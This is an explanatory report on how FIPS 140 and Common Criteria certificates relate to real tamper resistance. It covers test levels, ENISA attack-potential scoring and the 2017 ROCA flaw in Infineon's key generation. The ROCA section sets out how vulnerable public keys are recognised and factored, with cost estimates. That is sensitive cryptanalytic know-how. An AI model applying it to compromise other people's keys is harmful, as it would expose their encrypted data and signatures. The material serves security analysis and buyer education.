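# Whether FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certification predicts real tamper resistance

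## What do FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates certify?

FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria are the two main schemes that governments and large buyers use to decide whether to trust a chip, device or program with secrets. FIPS 140 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and use them to encrypt or sign. The Common Criteria, also known as ISO/IEC 15408, apply to almost any IT product, from smart cards to operating systems. In both schemes, a private laboratory examines a product that the vendor submits, normally at the vendor's expense. A government office, the certifying body, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a public certificate. FIPS 140 officially calls this "validation". Most buyers can't test a chip themselves, so they rely on the certificate. The certificate matters most where the person holding the device may be the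 attacker, as with bank cards. The same would be true of AI chips if a regulator or treaty partner relied on functions inside them to report their location or use.

The YubiKey 5, a typical certified device, is a small token from Yubico that proves its owner's identity at login with keys held in a chip. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) validated the chip and its firmware on 22 May 2026. NIST's *Certificate #5291* (2026) lists an overall Level 2, with Level 3 for physical security and "N/A" for non-invasive security, which means protection against attackers who only measure a chip from outside. The certificate therefore gives no grade for resistance to one of the main ways of extracting a key. The entry also calls the module a secure element, meaning a small chip built to keep keys secret even from someone who holds it. Yubico wrote that description, and NIST's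 *Validated Modules* warns that the agency has not verified vendors' descriptions.

An older certificate for the same product line, #3907, identifies the hardware more specifically. It covers two SLE78-family chips from the German company Infineon, according to *YubiKey 5 Cryptographic Module*, an entry in sec-certs, a database that researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic compile from public certification documents. Smart-card chip makers usually have the bare chip certified under the Common Criteria as well. A security key can therefore be covered by two certificates, one for the chip and one for the chip running the key vendor's firmware.

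### FIPS 140: modules, boundaries and levels

NIST runs the FIPS 140 programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* counts over 1,000 active modules and over 5,000 since the programme began. For US federal agencies, NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were plaintext. Vendors sometimes advertise a product as "FIPS compliant" rather than validated. Yubico's *YubiKey 5 FIPS Series and YubiHSM 2 FIPS* (2026) explains that this is a self-declared claim that no laboratory has verified, usually meaning that the product uses approved algorithms.

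A FIPS 140 validation covers only the module, whose evaluated boundary the vendor's documents define. The module may be a whole product or one component of a larger one. The laboratory does not examine anything outside the boundary, including the application that calls the module, the people who administer it, and the supply chain, for which the standard has no requirements.

The tested configuration matters too. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives the example of a validated software module run on an operating-system kernel that the laboratory did not test. The module is then outside the tested configuration, even where the programme's rules let the vendor or the user vouch for the move. Certificate #5291 likewise applies only when the owner sets up the YubiKey as the vendor's security policy specifies and keeps it in its approved mode,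 and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. Owners may not meet such conditions. The blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) repeats a sales engineer's remark that over 90 percent of his company's customers for FIPS-enabled hardware security modules (dedicated machines for storing keys) run them with FIPS mode off. This is hearsay from one unnamed person, but if it is even roughly right, most of those customers paid for a certificate that does not apply to the machine as they run it.

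The standard has four levels:

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms, correctly implemented, and no physical protection beyond ordinary production-grade parts.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show marks, and a check on the operator's role.
- Level 3 adds a hard coating or strong enclosure, circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover, and a check on the operator's individual identity.
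- Level 4 adds an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature.

WinMagic (2026), a disk-encryption company, describes Level 2 in similar terms when announcing its own validation, as does Crypto4A (2026), which makes hardware security modules, for Level 3. A module earns a separate grade in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of them, so the YubiKey 5 can hold Level 3 for physical security and still be a Level 2 module. NIST lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, at Level 1 with physical security marked "N/A". Its certificate is the same type as the YubiKey's but includes no claim about tampering.

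The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, in March 2019, and the programme began accepting submissions under it in September 2020. FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* mentions few major technical changes and several procedural ones. Yubico credits the new version with "significantly enhanced cryptographic protections", but NIST is the safer guide because Yubico has new devices to sell. Breaks of products with FIPS 140-2 certificates, which make up most of the record, are therefore still evidence about the scheme.

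NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could put FIPS 140-2 modules into new systems and scheduled all remaining 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list the next day. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) also dates the change to the 21st. By December, Hurst had counted 854 module records under FIPS 140-3.

The label "historical" means only that a module's paperwork is more than five years old or that the programme's rules have changed. Agencies should not put a historical module into a new system but may still buy it for an old one. A revoked certificate is no longer valid, and a vendor may not cite it to demonstrate compliance. Of two sec-certs entries for the YubiKey 4, an earlier model, one is historical and the other was revoked by NIST, with the recorded reason that "the firmware versions have a security flaw."

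### Common Criteria: the vendor's claim and the laboratory's check

FIPS 140 applies the same list of requirements to every module, while the Common Criteria give the vendor much more say in what is evaluated. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should withstand, the security functions that counter them, and the target of evaluation, which is the part of the product being evaluated. Vendors often start from a protection profile, a published template for a class of product such as smart cards.

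Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the process from the viewpoint of a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory. The evaluators follow the vendor's guidance to put the product into its evaluated configuration, then run the prescribed tests, look for vulnerabilities and record evidence for each verdict. Their full record, the evaluation technical report, goes to the certifying body and is not published. The public gets the security target and a certification report summarising the result, so a buyer can see what the vendor claimed and that the product passed, but not the laboratory's full account of which attacks it tried and how close they came to succeeding.

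The certificate therefore means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national body reviewed the work. Patel notes that a product can be certified without anyone examining its most-used features if the boundary left them out. A vendor can also exclude a function from the evaluation by assuming that something else will handle it. If the security target states that a company directory will handle authentication, the certificate depends on the directory doing so, and the laboratory does not test authentication. In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, mentions a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that the network interface was trustworthy, so the laboratory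 probably never tested it. She says "meets the criteria" means "meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope that was defined".

### EAL and AVA_VAN

Vendors advertise a grade called the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. Each level sets how much design documentation the vendor must hand over, how formal it must be, how the vendor must control its development process, and how much the laboratory tests. Each level also includes a vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, in which evaluators search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. AVA_VAN has its own scale, from 1 to 5, which specifies how capable an attacker the product must withstand. The standard expresses that capability as attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs.

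| EAL | Name in the standard | AVA_VAN in the package | Attacker the product must withstand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Functionally tested | 1 | Basic |
| 2 | Structurally tested | 2 | Basic |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | Basic |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | 4 | Moderate |
| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | 5 | High |
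| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |

The names in the second column all refer to what evaluators and developers did, so an EAL measures how closely a product was examined rather than how well it resists attack. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the Masaryk database, describes the underlying assumption that a product will most likely be secure if its development process is correct. More scrutiny should give more confidence that the product does what its security target claims, but it doesn't make those claims any stronger. The paper cites a study by Shapiro of a version of Windows that held an EAL4 certificate in 2004. The evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, which few people would assume of users on the internet. The paper also cites work by Beckert and colleagues on a gap at the top of the scale, where the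 standard requires formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation.

AVA_VAN is much closer to what a buyer means by tamper resistance, because it specifies an attacker. Vendors may raise it, or any other single component, above the EAL's default, and the certificate then has a plus sign. Smart-card chips commonly combine EAL4 or EAL5 with AVA_VAN.5, so an EAL4+ chip may have faced a tougher attack than an ordinary EAL5 product. But the plus can also stand for something unrelated to attack, such as a procedure for handling reported flaws, and only the full list of components shows which. The United States has dropped the EAL scale in favour of what it calls exact conformance, under which every product in a category meets the same protection profile, with nothing added or left out.

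### Three ways to attack a secure element

An attacker who holds a chip can try to extract its keys in three main ways. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures the chip's calculation time, current draw or radio emissions. These may vary slightly with the bits of the key, so an attacker who records enough operations can work out those bits. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip with a voltage spike, a flash of light or an electromagnetic pulse, timed to cause a useful error. The chip might skip a PIN check, for example, or return a faulty signature from which the attacker can calculate the key. In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the chip and places fine needles on its internal wiring to read data as it passes, or cuts and reconnects circuits to switch off a protection.

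These families overlap, since a laser fault attack usually requires opening the package first. The certificates also cover them unevenly. The coatings and enclosures in the FIPS 140 levels mainly make a device harder to open, but a side-channel attacker may never need to open it. An AVA_VAN.5 evaluation of a smart-card chip is supposed to cover all three families.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

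Whether a certificate predicts tamper resistance depends on what the prediction is.

The comparison test is whether certified products are harder to break than uncertified ones that do the same job. Purchasing rules such as the US federal one are based on the assumption that they are. The assumption is hard to check because researchers choose targets for their own reasons and may pay more attention to a product because it has a certificate.

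The level test checks whether products certified at higher levels are harder to attack. The answer may depend on which level is used. AVA_VAN or the FIPS 140 physical security level may predict resistance to physical attack better than an EAL or an overall FIPS 140 level, which may predict little.

The claim test is the narrowest. It checks whether a certificate's specific claim stays true for as long as the certificate is valid. The revoked YubiKey 4 certificate failed it. The YubiKey 5's certificate, #5291, is valid until 21 May 2031. If someone extracted a key from the device before then by recording its electromagnetic emissions, the certificate's claim could still be true, because the certificate gives no grade for non-invasive security.

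## How is resistance to physical attack tested and graded?

To test physical resistance under FIPS 140, a laboratory checks that the module has each property on a fixed list. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators look for ways to attack the product and try them. How hard they try depends on the AVA_VAN grade in the security target. For a smart-card chip at AVA_VAN.5, specialists spend months trying to extract its secrets, then score the effort each successful attack would take. For a router under a US protection profile, evaluators mostly search public sources for known flaws.

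### Physical requirements under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 laboratories follow the test methods in ISO/IEC 24759, which lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take for each requirement. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) gives NIST's changes to those methods. The details depend on the hardware, since a single chip has a coating to test, while a boxed appliance has doors, vents and screws.

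At FIPS 140 Level 1, the tester only inspects the module and the vendor's documents to confirm that the parts are production-grade and have the usual coating against damp and damage.

At Level 2, the covering must also be opaque to hide the circuits, and any removable cover needs a tamper-evident seal or a pick-resistant lock. The tester examines the covering, tries to get past it, and checks whether the attempt leaves visible marks. The marks protect the owner only if someone later looks for them, so they don't help when a thief keeps the device.

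At Level 3, the tester attacks the coating or enclosure with tools to check that removing it would probably wreck the module. The tester also opens the covers of a working module to see whether it erases its keys. Level 3 also covers abnormal temperature and voltage. The vendor can build in circuits that shut the module down or erase its keys outside the normal range (called "environmental failure protection" in the standard), or the laboratory can push the module outside that range and check that it stays secure.

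Level 4 no longer allows that alternative, so the module must have the protective circuits. The tester tries to cut, drill or dissolve a way through the module's envelope and checks that the keys are gone. The vendor must also protect the module against deliberately induced faults. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a certification consultancy, likewise lists environmental failure protection as a new requirement at Level 4, and lists new requirements for tamper-evident seals at Level 3.

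The tests are physical, and destructive at the upper levels. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has a section on suggested tools for testing. Each requirement is graded pass or fail, and the grade doesn't record how much effort the tester needed. Two coatings can both earn Level 3 even if one would delay a skilled attacker for an afternoon and the other for a year. A new certificate may not always involve new tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025), a log of changes to the programme's guidance, includes a September 2025 item on reusing evidence from physical tests.

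Lawlor (2025), in slides for the testing company Lightship Security, calls the validation process "highly prescriptive" and tells vendors that success depends on preparation and disciplined documentation. With a prescriptive method, two laboratories should reach the same result on the same module, and a buyer can look up what Level 3 requires. But a laboratory can follow every step correctly and still miss an attack that isn't on the list.

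### Does FIPS 140-3 test for side-channel attacks?

On paper it does. ISO/IEC 19790, the standard behind FIPS 140-3, has a section on non-invasive security that calls for testing at Levels 3 and 4. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17825, supplies the test metrics for those two levels, and ISO/IEC (2024) has issued a new edition of it. ISO/IEC covers three kinds of attack there:

- timing attacks
- simple analysis, in which the attacker reads key bits from the shape of one or a few recordings of power use or emissions
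- differential analysis, in which the attacker compares many recordings statistically

Some vendor pages present mitigation testing as current practice. UpGuard's *What is FIPS 140-3?* lists it as a new feature of the standard, using metrics that NIST defines in SP 800-140F. Corsec also describes the standard's section on mitigation as containing testing requirements.

NIST's record gives little support for this. ISO/IEC 19790 leaves the choice of approved test metrics to an annex, which a national authority may replace. *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020), which UpGuard cites, replaced the annex for the US and Canadian programme in March 2020. NIST has not revised it since, although it has revised the companion documents on approved security functions and key establishment twice each. The guidance log, which runs from September 2020 to September 2025,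 has no entry on metrics for non-invasive testing. The closest is an item from May 2021 on "mitigation of other attacks", the section where a vendor can describe protections that the standard does not otherwise test.

An unrevised document is weak evidence on its own, and the certificates are stronger. The "N/A" for non-invasive security on the YubiKey 5's certificate could mean that the programme had no approved test to apply, or that Yubico claimed no protection of this kind. Either way, the module reached Level 3 for physical security without a grade for side-channel resistance. FIPS 140-3 therefore names side-channel attacks but probably does not require resistance to them for validation. Unless a certificate gives a grade for non-invasive security, a buyer should assume that nobody tested the module against these attacks.

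This could change if NIST adopts newer text. atsec's *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* announces new editions of both underlying standards, but FIPS 140-3 adopted the 2012 and 2017 editions and does not automatically update to new ones.

### The five grades of AVA_VAN

The Common Criteria's AVA_VAN grades differ in the attacker that a product must withstand and in the material that evaluators search for weaknesses. At every grade, the evaluators also run penetration tests on the weaknesses they find. For smart cards and similar chips, they calculate attack potential from a points table. The last column below shows the score a product needs to count as resistant to each grade's attacker.

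| Grade | Where the evaluators look for weaknesses | Attacker the product must withstand | Lowest score allowed for any working attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | Basic | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the vendor's design documents | Basic | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also the source code or circuit design | Enhanced-basic | 21 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | The same material, searched methodically | Moderate | 25 |
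| AVA_VAN.5 | The same material, with a more advanced search | High | 31 |

A higher score means a more difficult attack. A chip can pass AVA_VAN.5 even if some attacks on it work, as long as each of those attacks scores at least 31.

The points come from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The document supports the EU's certification scheme, which builds on the Common Criteria. ENISA lists version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies. The text follows the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on the experience of European evaluators and on input from the smart-card industry. Chip makers therefore help write the scale that is used to grade their chips. They have an interest in the result, but they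 also know more than most people about how attackers get into chips.

### How evaluators score an attack

ENISA divides an attack into two phases. Identification is the work of finding the attack and showing that it succeeds, including building any equipment. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes that a different person repeats the attack, using a script from the first attacker that gives every step, which is cautious because rival criminals may not share their methods. Evaluators score both phases and add the results.

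Six factors contribute points:

- Elapsed time. Less than an hour earns nothing, while more than a month earns 5 points for finding the attack and 8 for repeating it. An attack that would take over four months can earn 6 and 10, but only if the evaluators can justify the estimate by extrapolating from measurements.
- Expertise. A proficient attacker can follow existing procedures and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can devise new attacks, or adapt a published one to a new target. The top band is for attacks that need experts in several distinct fields.
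- Knowledge of the product. The bands run from public information, through documents available under a non-disclosure agreement, to design data that only a few of the developer's staff can reach.
- Access. This is the number of samples the attacker needs, for instance because some attempts destroy the chip. If the vendor claims the chip's package as part of its protection, a package that is hard to remove adds further points.
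- Equipment. ENISA grades it mainly by purchase price. Tools up to €10,000 are "standard", tools between €10,000 and €200,000 are "specialized", and anything dearer is "bespoke". A high-end graphics card is standard and a high-end laser workstation is specialized. A high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits inside a chip, is bespoke.
- Open samples. These are test versions of the product on which the evaluator can run any software or switch off some protections. They count only towards finding the attack.

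An invented example shows how the points add up. Suppose a login token signs only after the user enters the right PIN, and an expert finds a way to make the chip skip the PIN check with a laser pulse. The expert spends three weeks on the attack, works from a manual obtained under a non-disclosure agreement, and destroys 15 chips. The resulting script then lets a less skilled accomplice unlock a stolen token in two days on the same kind of laser workstation.

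| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | Two days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Under non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Nothing beyond the script | 0 |
| Access | 15 chips | 1 | Fewer than 10 chips | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | Not counted | – |
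| Total | | 14 | | 10 |

The attack scores 24, which is in the 21 to 24 band, so the token resists enhanced-basic attackers but not moderate ones. It could still pass AVA_VAN.3, but this attack alone would rule out AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

Small changes in the attack can change which level the token passes. If repeating the attack took ten days instead of two, it would score 6 points for time instead of 4. That would raise the total to 26, and the token could pass AVA_VAN.4. If the attack also needed bespoke equipment in both phases, the total would be 30, one point short of AVA_VAN.5.

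A change in the design could matter far more. Suppose every token held the same master key and the attacker extracted it in the first phase. Under ENISA's general rule, repeating such an attack earns no points because the script can contain the key. The score would then be 14, in the lowest band, and the product would fail every AVA_VAN grade, although breaking into the first chip was just as hard as before.

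Scores can also fall with time. The work of developing a new attack technique counts towards the score only until a date that the certifying body sets later. If published methods let a proficient attacker find the laser attack within a week, finding it would add 10 points instead of 14. The total would drop to 20, and the unchanged token would no longer meet AVA_VAN.3. An AVA_VAN grade therefore reflects the attacks and tools available when the product was evaluated.

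### What a pass at AVA_VAN.5 allows

The threshold of 31 can sound higher than it is. Finding an attack earns 15 points if it takes an expert more than a month, with specialized equipment, fewer than ten chips and documents available under a non-disclosure agreement. Repeating it on each new chip earns 16 more if it takes another expert more than a month with similar equipment, for a total of exactly 31. A chip could therefore pass AVA_VAN.5 even though an expert with less than €200,000 of equipment can extract its key in weeks. That may be adequate for a bank card, since the owner will report it missing and the bank will cancel it, but it may be less adequate if a single key is worth a great deal for years.

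ENISA has a category called "not practical" for attacks that are too slow to be useful, which automatically gives the highest rating. If a system disables a lost card within days, an attack that takes a week is not practical. If a card holds keys for the whole system, an attack may count as successful even if it takes a year. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general threshold, but prefers to decide case by case.

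The same category applies to attacks that use up too many samples. The limit for finding an attack is 2,000 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower, where *n* is the number of products the vendor expects to make. The limit for repeating one is the lower of 500 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). For a run of 20,000 chips, the limits are 1,025 and 248. Smaller production runs can have lower limits, on the assumption that attackers will have fewer copies available, so an attack on them can count as impractical after using fewer samples.

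### What the evaluators do to the chip

At AVA_VAN.5, ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch to take about three person-months, after the evaluators have analysed it for weaknesses. It expects a composite evaluation, which covers a product built on an already certified chip, to take between one and three person-months. Laboratories can depart from these figures if they give the certifying body their reasons.

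ENISA also provides a catalogue of attacks that the laboratory must at least consider. It covers:

- opening the chip to read or alter its circuits
- defeating the sensors that watch for abnormal light, voltage, frequency or temperature
- causing faults, and working out keys from the faulty results
- side-channel attacks
- misuse of the factory's test features
- attacks on the random number generator
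- software attacks, including attempts by one application on a card to reach another's data

The laboratory and the certifying body select the attacks that suit the product, and ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new ones. The public catalogue only outlines the attacks, and the certifying bodies can supply more detailed descriptions and example scores. Withholding these details from the public limits the spread of attack instructions, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a laboratory's list was up to date.

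Side-channel testing at this grade is much more demanding than a FIPS 140-3 certificate normally implies. Evaluators measure power use and electromagnetic emissions separately, because a chip with good protection against power analysis may still leak through its emissions. In a profiled attack, they record measurements from a copy of the chip whose key they know, build a model of how it leaks, and use the model on the target. Some profiled attacks use machine learning. If software protections hide the leak, evaluators can ask for open samples with those protections off, measure the leak, and estimate how many recordings an attacker would need with them on.

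This help from the vendor makes an evaluation faster, but the evaluators must then calculate the points twice, once for what they did with the open samples and once for an attacker who has none. They normally take the lower figure. In the invented laser attack, open samples under a non-disclosure agreement might cut the search to four days and fewer than ten chips. That would remove 2 points but add 2 for the samples, so finding the attack would score 14 either way. ENISA expects the two figures to be close and asks for further analysis if they aren't.

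The main limit on testing is time. Evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, according to ENISA, while a patient adversary could spend years. Evaluators therefore estimate how long some attacks would take, and they often estimate the effort needed to repeat an attack without actually repeating it. A sound estimate may be good enough for a known technique, but nobody can estimate the effort needed for an attack that the evaluators didn't think of.

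The score also depends on judgement, such as whether an attacker counts as expert or merely proficient, or whether two similar test benches count as one. The thresholds are only four to six points apart, so one such decision can determine whether a product passes. The vendor, which normally pays the laboratory, sees the calculation and can challenge it before certification. If the vendor and laboratory can't agree, the certifying body decides. The public can't review these decisions because the points appear in the evaluators' unpublished report. But anyone can use the same table to score a published attack, such as EUCLEAK, the 2024 electromagnetic attack on Infineon's security chips.

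Even with these limits, AVA_VAN.5 is stronger evidence of tamper resistance than a FIPS 140 level, because specialists have tried to extract secrets from the actual chip and had to report what they achieved.

### The basic-attacker survey in US evaluations

In the United States, by contrast, protection profiles generally use AVA_VAN.1, in which evaluators survey public sources for weaknesses and test the ones that might apply to the product. ND iTC's *ND Supporting Document* (2025), the evaluation guide that accompanies the profile for network devices such as routers and firewalls, has an annex on this work that covers the sources of information, the process for analysis, the reporting, and the public vulnerability databases to search.

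The rest of a US evaluation consists largely of prescribed tests of what the product does. Patel describes an evaluator building broken certificate chains to see whether a router rejects them for the right reason. A laboratory might also offer a device one encryption algorithm at a time and compare what it accepts with what the vendor claimed. Such tests catch errors, such as a device accepting an outdated protocol that its vendor says it rejects. Patel's experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, but he ties each kind of failure to the published methodology.

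Like FIPS 140 testing, a US Common Criteria evaluation consists mostly of checking a list. The list gives buyers consistent results, and the survey checks the product for publicly known flaws, but neither is designed to find new physical attacks. The profile for network devices has long assumed that the owner keeps the device in a physically protected place, so a router can hold a Common Criteria certificate without anyone having opened its case to look for keys.

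## How did certified devices come to generate breakable keys?

If a chip generates keys that an outsider can work out, an attacker doesn't need physical access to it. In October 2017, researchers from Masaryk University and two partner institutions announced that they could work out keys generated by security chips from Infineon, which supplies Yubico and many smart card makers. Products with these chips held certificates under both schemes, including Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+.

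The researchers called the attack ROCA, short for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". The attacker uses ordinary computers to compute the private key from the public key alone, which owners give out so that other people can check their signatures or send them encrypted messages. Unlike EUCLEAK, the 2024 attack on Infineon chips, ROCA requires neither the device nor measuring equipment, so a chip's coatings, sensors and side-channel protections don't prevent it.

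In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues trace the flaw to a software library that Infineon had supplied with its chips since at least 2012. They estimate that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. Without access to the library's code, they found the flaw by studying large numbers of keys that they had generated on Infineon cards and exported.

### How Infineon's library built its primes

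An RSA key pair starts with two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. Their product, *N*, is part of the public key, and anyone who can factor *N* can calculate the private key. In a 2048-bit key, each prime has 1024 bits.

The simplest way to find a prime for an RSA key is to pick a random number of the right size, test whether it is prime, and try again if it isn't. This is slow on a smart card's small processor. Schubert (2017) notes in *ROCA*, a blog post for the security company RSA, that many users will pull a card out of the reader if it seems to hang. Chip makers therefore use shortcuts that produce candidates more likely to be prime. Infineon's was called "Fast Prime". Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* dates the shortcut's foundations to 2000 and its first use to about ten years later, "after thorough reviews".

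Every prime from Fast Prime had the form

*p* = *k*·*M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the first *n* primes, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. The library used *n* = 71 for 1024-bit keys and *n* = 126 for 2048-bit keys, so every key of a given length shared the same *M*. Only *k* and *a* were random. Because 65537 is a prime that does not divide *M*, no number of this form is divisible by any prime factor of *M*. The chip therefore never spent time testing candidates divisible by small primes such as 3 or 5.

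A small example shows how much randomness this removed. Suppose *M* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210. But 65537 leaves 17, and the successive powers of 17 leave 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173 and 1 before the cycle repeats. Fast Prime could therefore produce only primes with one of these 12 remainders. With this *M*, it could produce 211, 227 and 257 but not 223, which leaves 13.

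The loss of randomness comes from using one exponent for all the small primes at once. The remainders of the powers of 65537 repeat every 2 steps on division by 3, every 4 on division by 5, and every 6 on division by 7. Each cycle covers every remainder that a large prime could leave. If the chip chose a position in each cycle independently, it would have 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 combinations. With one exponent, the cycles move together and repeat after 12 steps, so only 12 combinations are possible. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, point out that replacing 65537 with another number wouldn't help, since no number has more than 12 different powers modulo 210.

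The loss of randomness grows quickly with *M*. For a 512-bit key, an ordinary prime could leave any of about 2^216 remainders when divided by *M*, but Fast Prime used only about 2^62 of them. Including the randomness in *k*, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness. Similarly, a prime in a 2048-bit key had roughly 309 bits instead of about 1,024. That is still far too many to guess, so a test that only counted random bits might have passed the keys. They were weak because their primes had a structure that an attacker could exploit.

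Building primes from smaller parts need not lose much randomness. In 2006, Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published a smart-card method similar to Infineon's, but theirs starts from a fresh random number and loses only about half a bit. Nemec and colleagues noticed the resemblance, and Bernstein and Lange guess that Infineon oversimplified the published method by dropping the random starting point.

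### How to recognise a vulnerable public key

The pattern in the primes carries over to the public key, because if *p* and *q* each leave the same remainder as a power of 65537 when divided by *M*, so does their product *N*. In the example with 210, primes that leave 47 and 79 give an *N* that leaves 143, which is also among the 12 values. An ordinary key would pass this test about one time in four, so 210 is too small to be reliable. With the real *M* for 512-bit keys, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 2^154.

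A program checks a key by looking for an exponent *c* such that 65537^*c* leaves the same remainder as *N* on division by *M*. Finding such an exponent, known as a discrete logarithm, is normally very hard, but it is easy here because the number of possible powers has only small factors, so the program can solve many small problems and combine the answers. The check takes microseconds on a laptop. Nemec and colleagues ran it on 3 million keys from Infineon's library and 1 million from OpenSSL, a widely used free cryptographic library, and it made no errors.

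The detection tool they published in October 2017 used an even simpler check. Every vulnerable public modulus *N* leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. An ordinary key can leave any of 10 remainders when divided by 11 and any of 36 when divided by 37. Owners could use the tool to test their own keys, but attackers could also use it to find vulnerable keys in a large collection of public keys.

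### From the public key to the private key

Recognising a vulnerable key doesn't reveal its primes. To find them, the researchers adapted a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996. An attacker who knows about half the bits of one prime can use the method to compute the rest quickly. The known half can be the prime's leading bits or its remainder on division by a large enough number. For a 2048-bit key, the divisor must have more than 512 bits.

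The calculation works as follows:

1. The attacker guesses the remainder *r*, so that *p* = *k*·*M* + *r* and only *k* is unknown. The expression *x*·*M* + *r* is then divisible by *p* when *x* = *k*.
2. The attacker doesn't know *p*, but does know *N*, which is a multiple of *p*. By combining the expression with *N*, the attacker writes down a set of polynomials that are all divisible by the same power of *p* when *x* = *k*.
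3. An algorithm called LLL finds a combination of these polynomials with small coefficients, so small that its value at *x* = *k* must be less than that power of *p*.
4. A multiple of a number that is smaller than the number itself can only be zero. This leaves an ordinary equation, which standard software can solve for *k*.

If a guess for *r* is wrong, the result doesn't divide *N*, and the attacker tries the next one. For a 2048-bit key, *M* has 971 bits and the attacker would need up to about 2^255 guesses, which is too many to be practical.

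The researchers' main advance was to replace *M* with a smaller divisor, *M′*, which left fewer remainders to guess. This worked because the pattern in *p* also holds for any divisor of *M*, and Coppersmith's method needs far fewer than 971 bits. In the example, dropping the factor 7 leaves 30 and cuts the possible remainders from 12 to 4, while dropping 5 instead leaves 42 and cuts them only to 6. The researchers therefore searched for the divisor that removed the most guesses while losing the fewest bits. For 2048-bit keys, a 552-bit *M′* reduced the search to about 21 billion guesses.

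The table shows the worst-case time and cost of an attack for common key lengths, based on one core of a 2014 Intel server processor and Amazon's 2017 prices. On average, an attack takes half as long and costs half as much.

| Key length (bits) | Guesses | Time per guess | Total time on one core | Rented computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 600,000 | 12 milliseconds | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
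| 1024 | 550 million | 15 milliseconds | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 | 21 billion | 0.2 seconds | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 | 8 × 10^29 | 19 minutes | 3 × 10^25 years | Not feasible |
| 4096 | 4 × 10^16 | 1.1 seconds | 1.3 billion years | Not feasible |

Longer keys weren't always safer. The library used the same *M* for 3072-bit keys as for 2048-bit keys, so an attacker targeting a 3072-bit key can discard less of *M* and must make more guesses. It used a much larger *M* for 4096-bit keys, which makes them weaker than 3072-bit keys against this attack, although the attack is impractical against both.

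Attackers can divide the total of 141 processor-years among as many processors as they like. Infineon gave an average of about 50 processor-years for a 2048-bit key and noted that 600 processors would finish in a month.

The researchers broke randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, but breaking a random 2048-bit key would have cost too much. They instead generated 137,000 keys on a vulnerable card, picked the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, and broke each within a week. The 141-year figure is therefore a well-supported extrapolation. Bernstein and Lange wrote their own attack from the limited details released in October, and the original team confirmed that it worked on real Infineon keys. The second version of Bernstein and Lange's attack ran 5 to 25 percent faster than the published figures. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, added a notice of faster attacks to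 its *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) on 7 November.

### Did the certificates cover key generation?

Certified products included the vulnerable library. Germany's certifying body, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), issued a certificate for Infineon's M7892 B11 chip on 11 September 2012, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. The product name on the certificate includes "optional RSA2048/4096 v1.02.013", the library version that generated the weak keys. A renewed certificate lists the same version (BSI, 2015).

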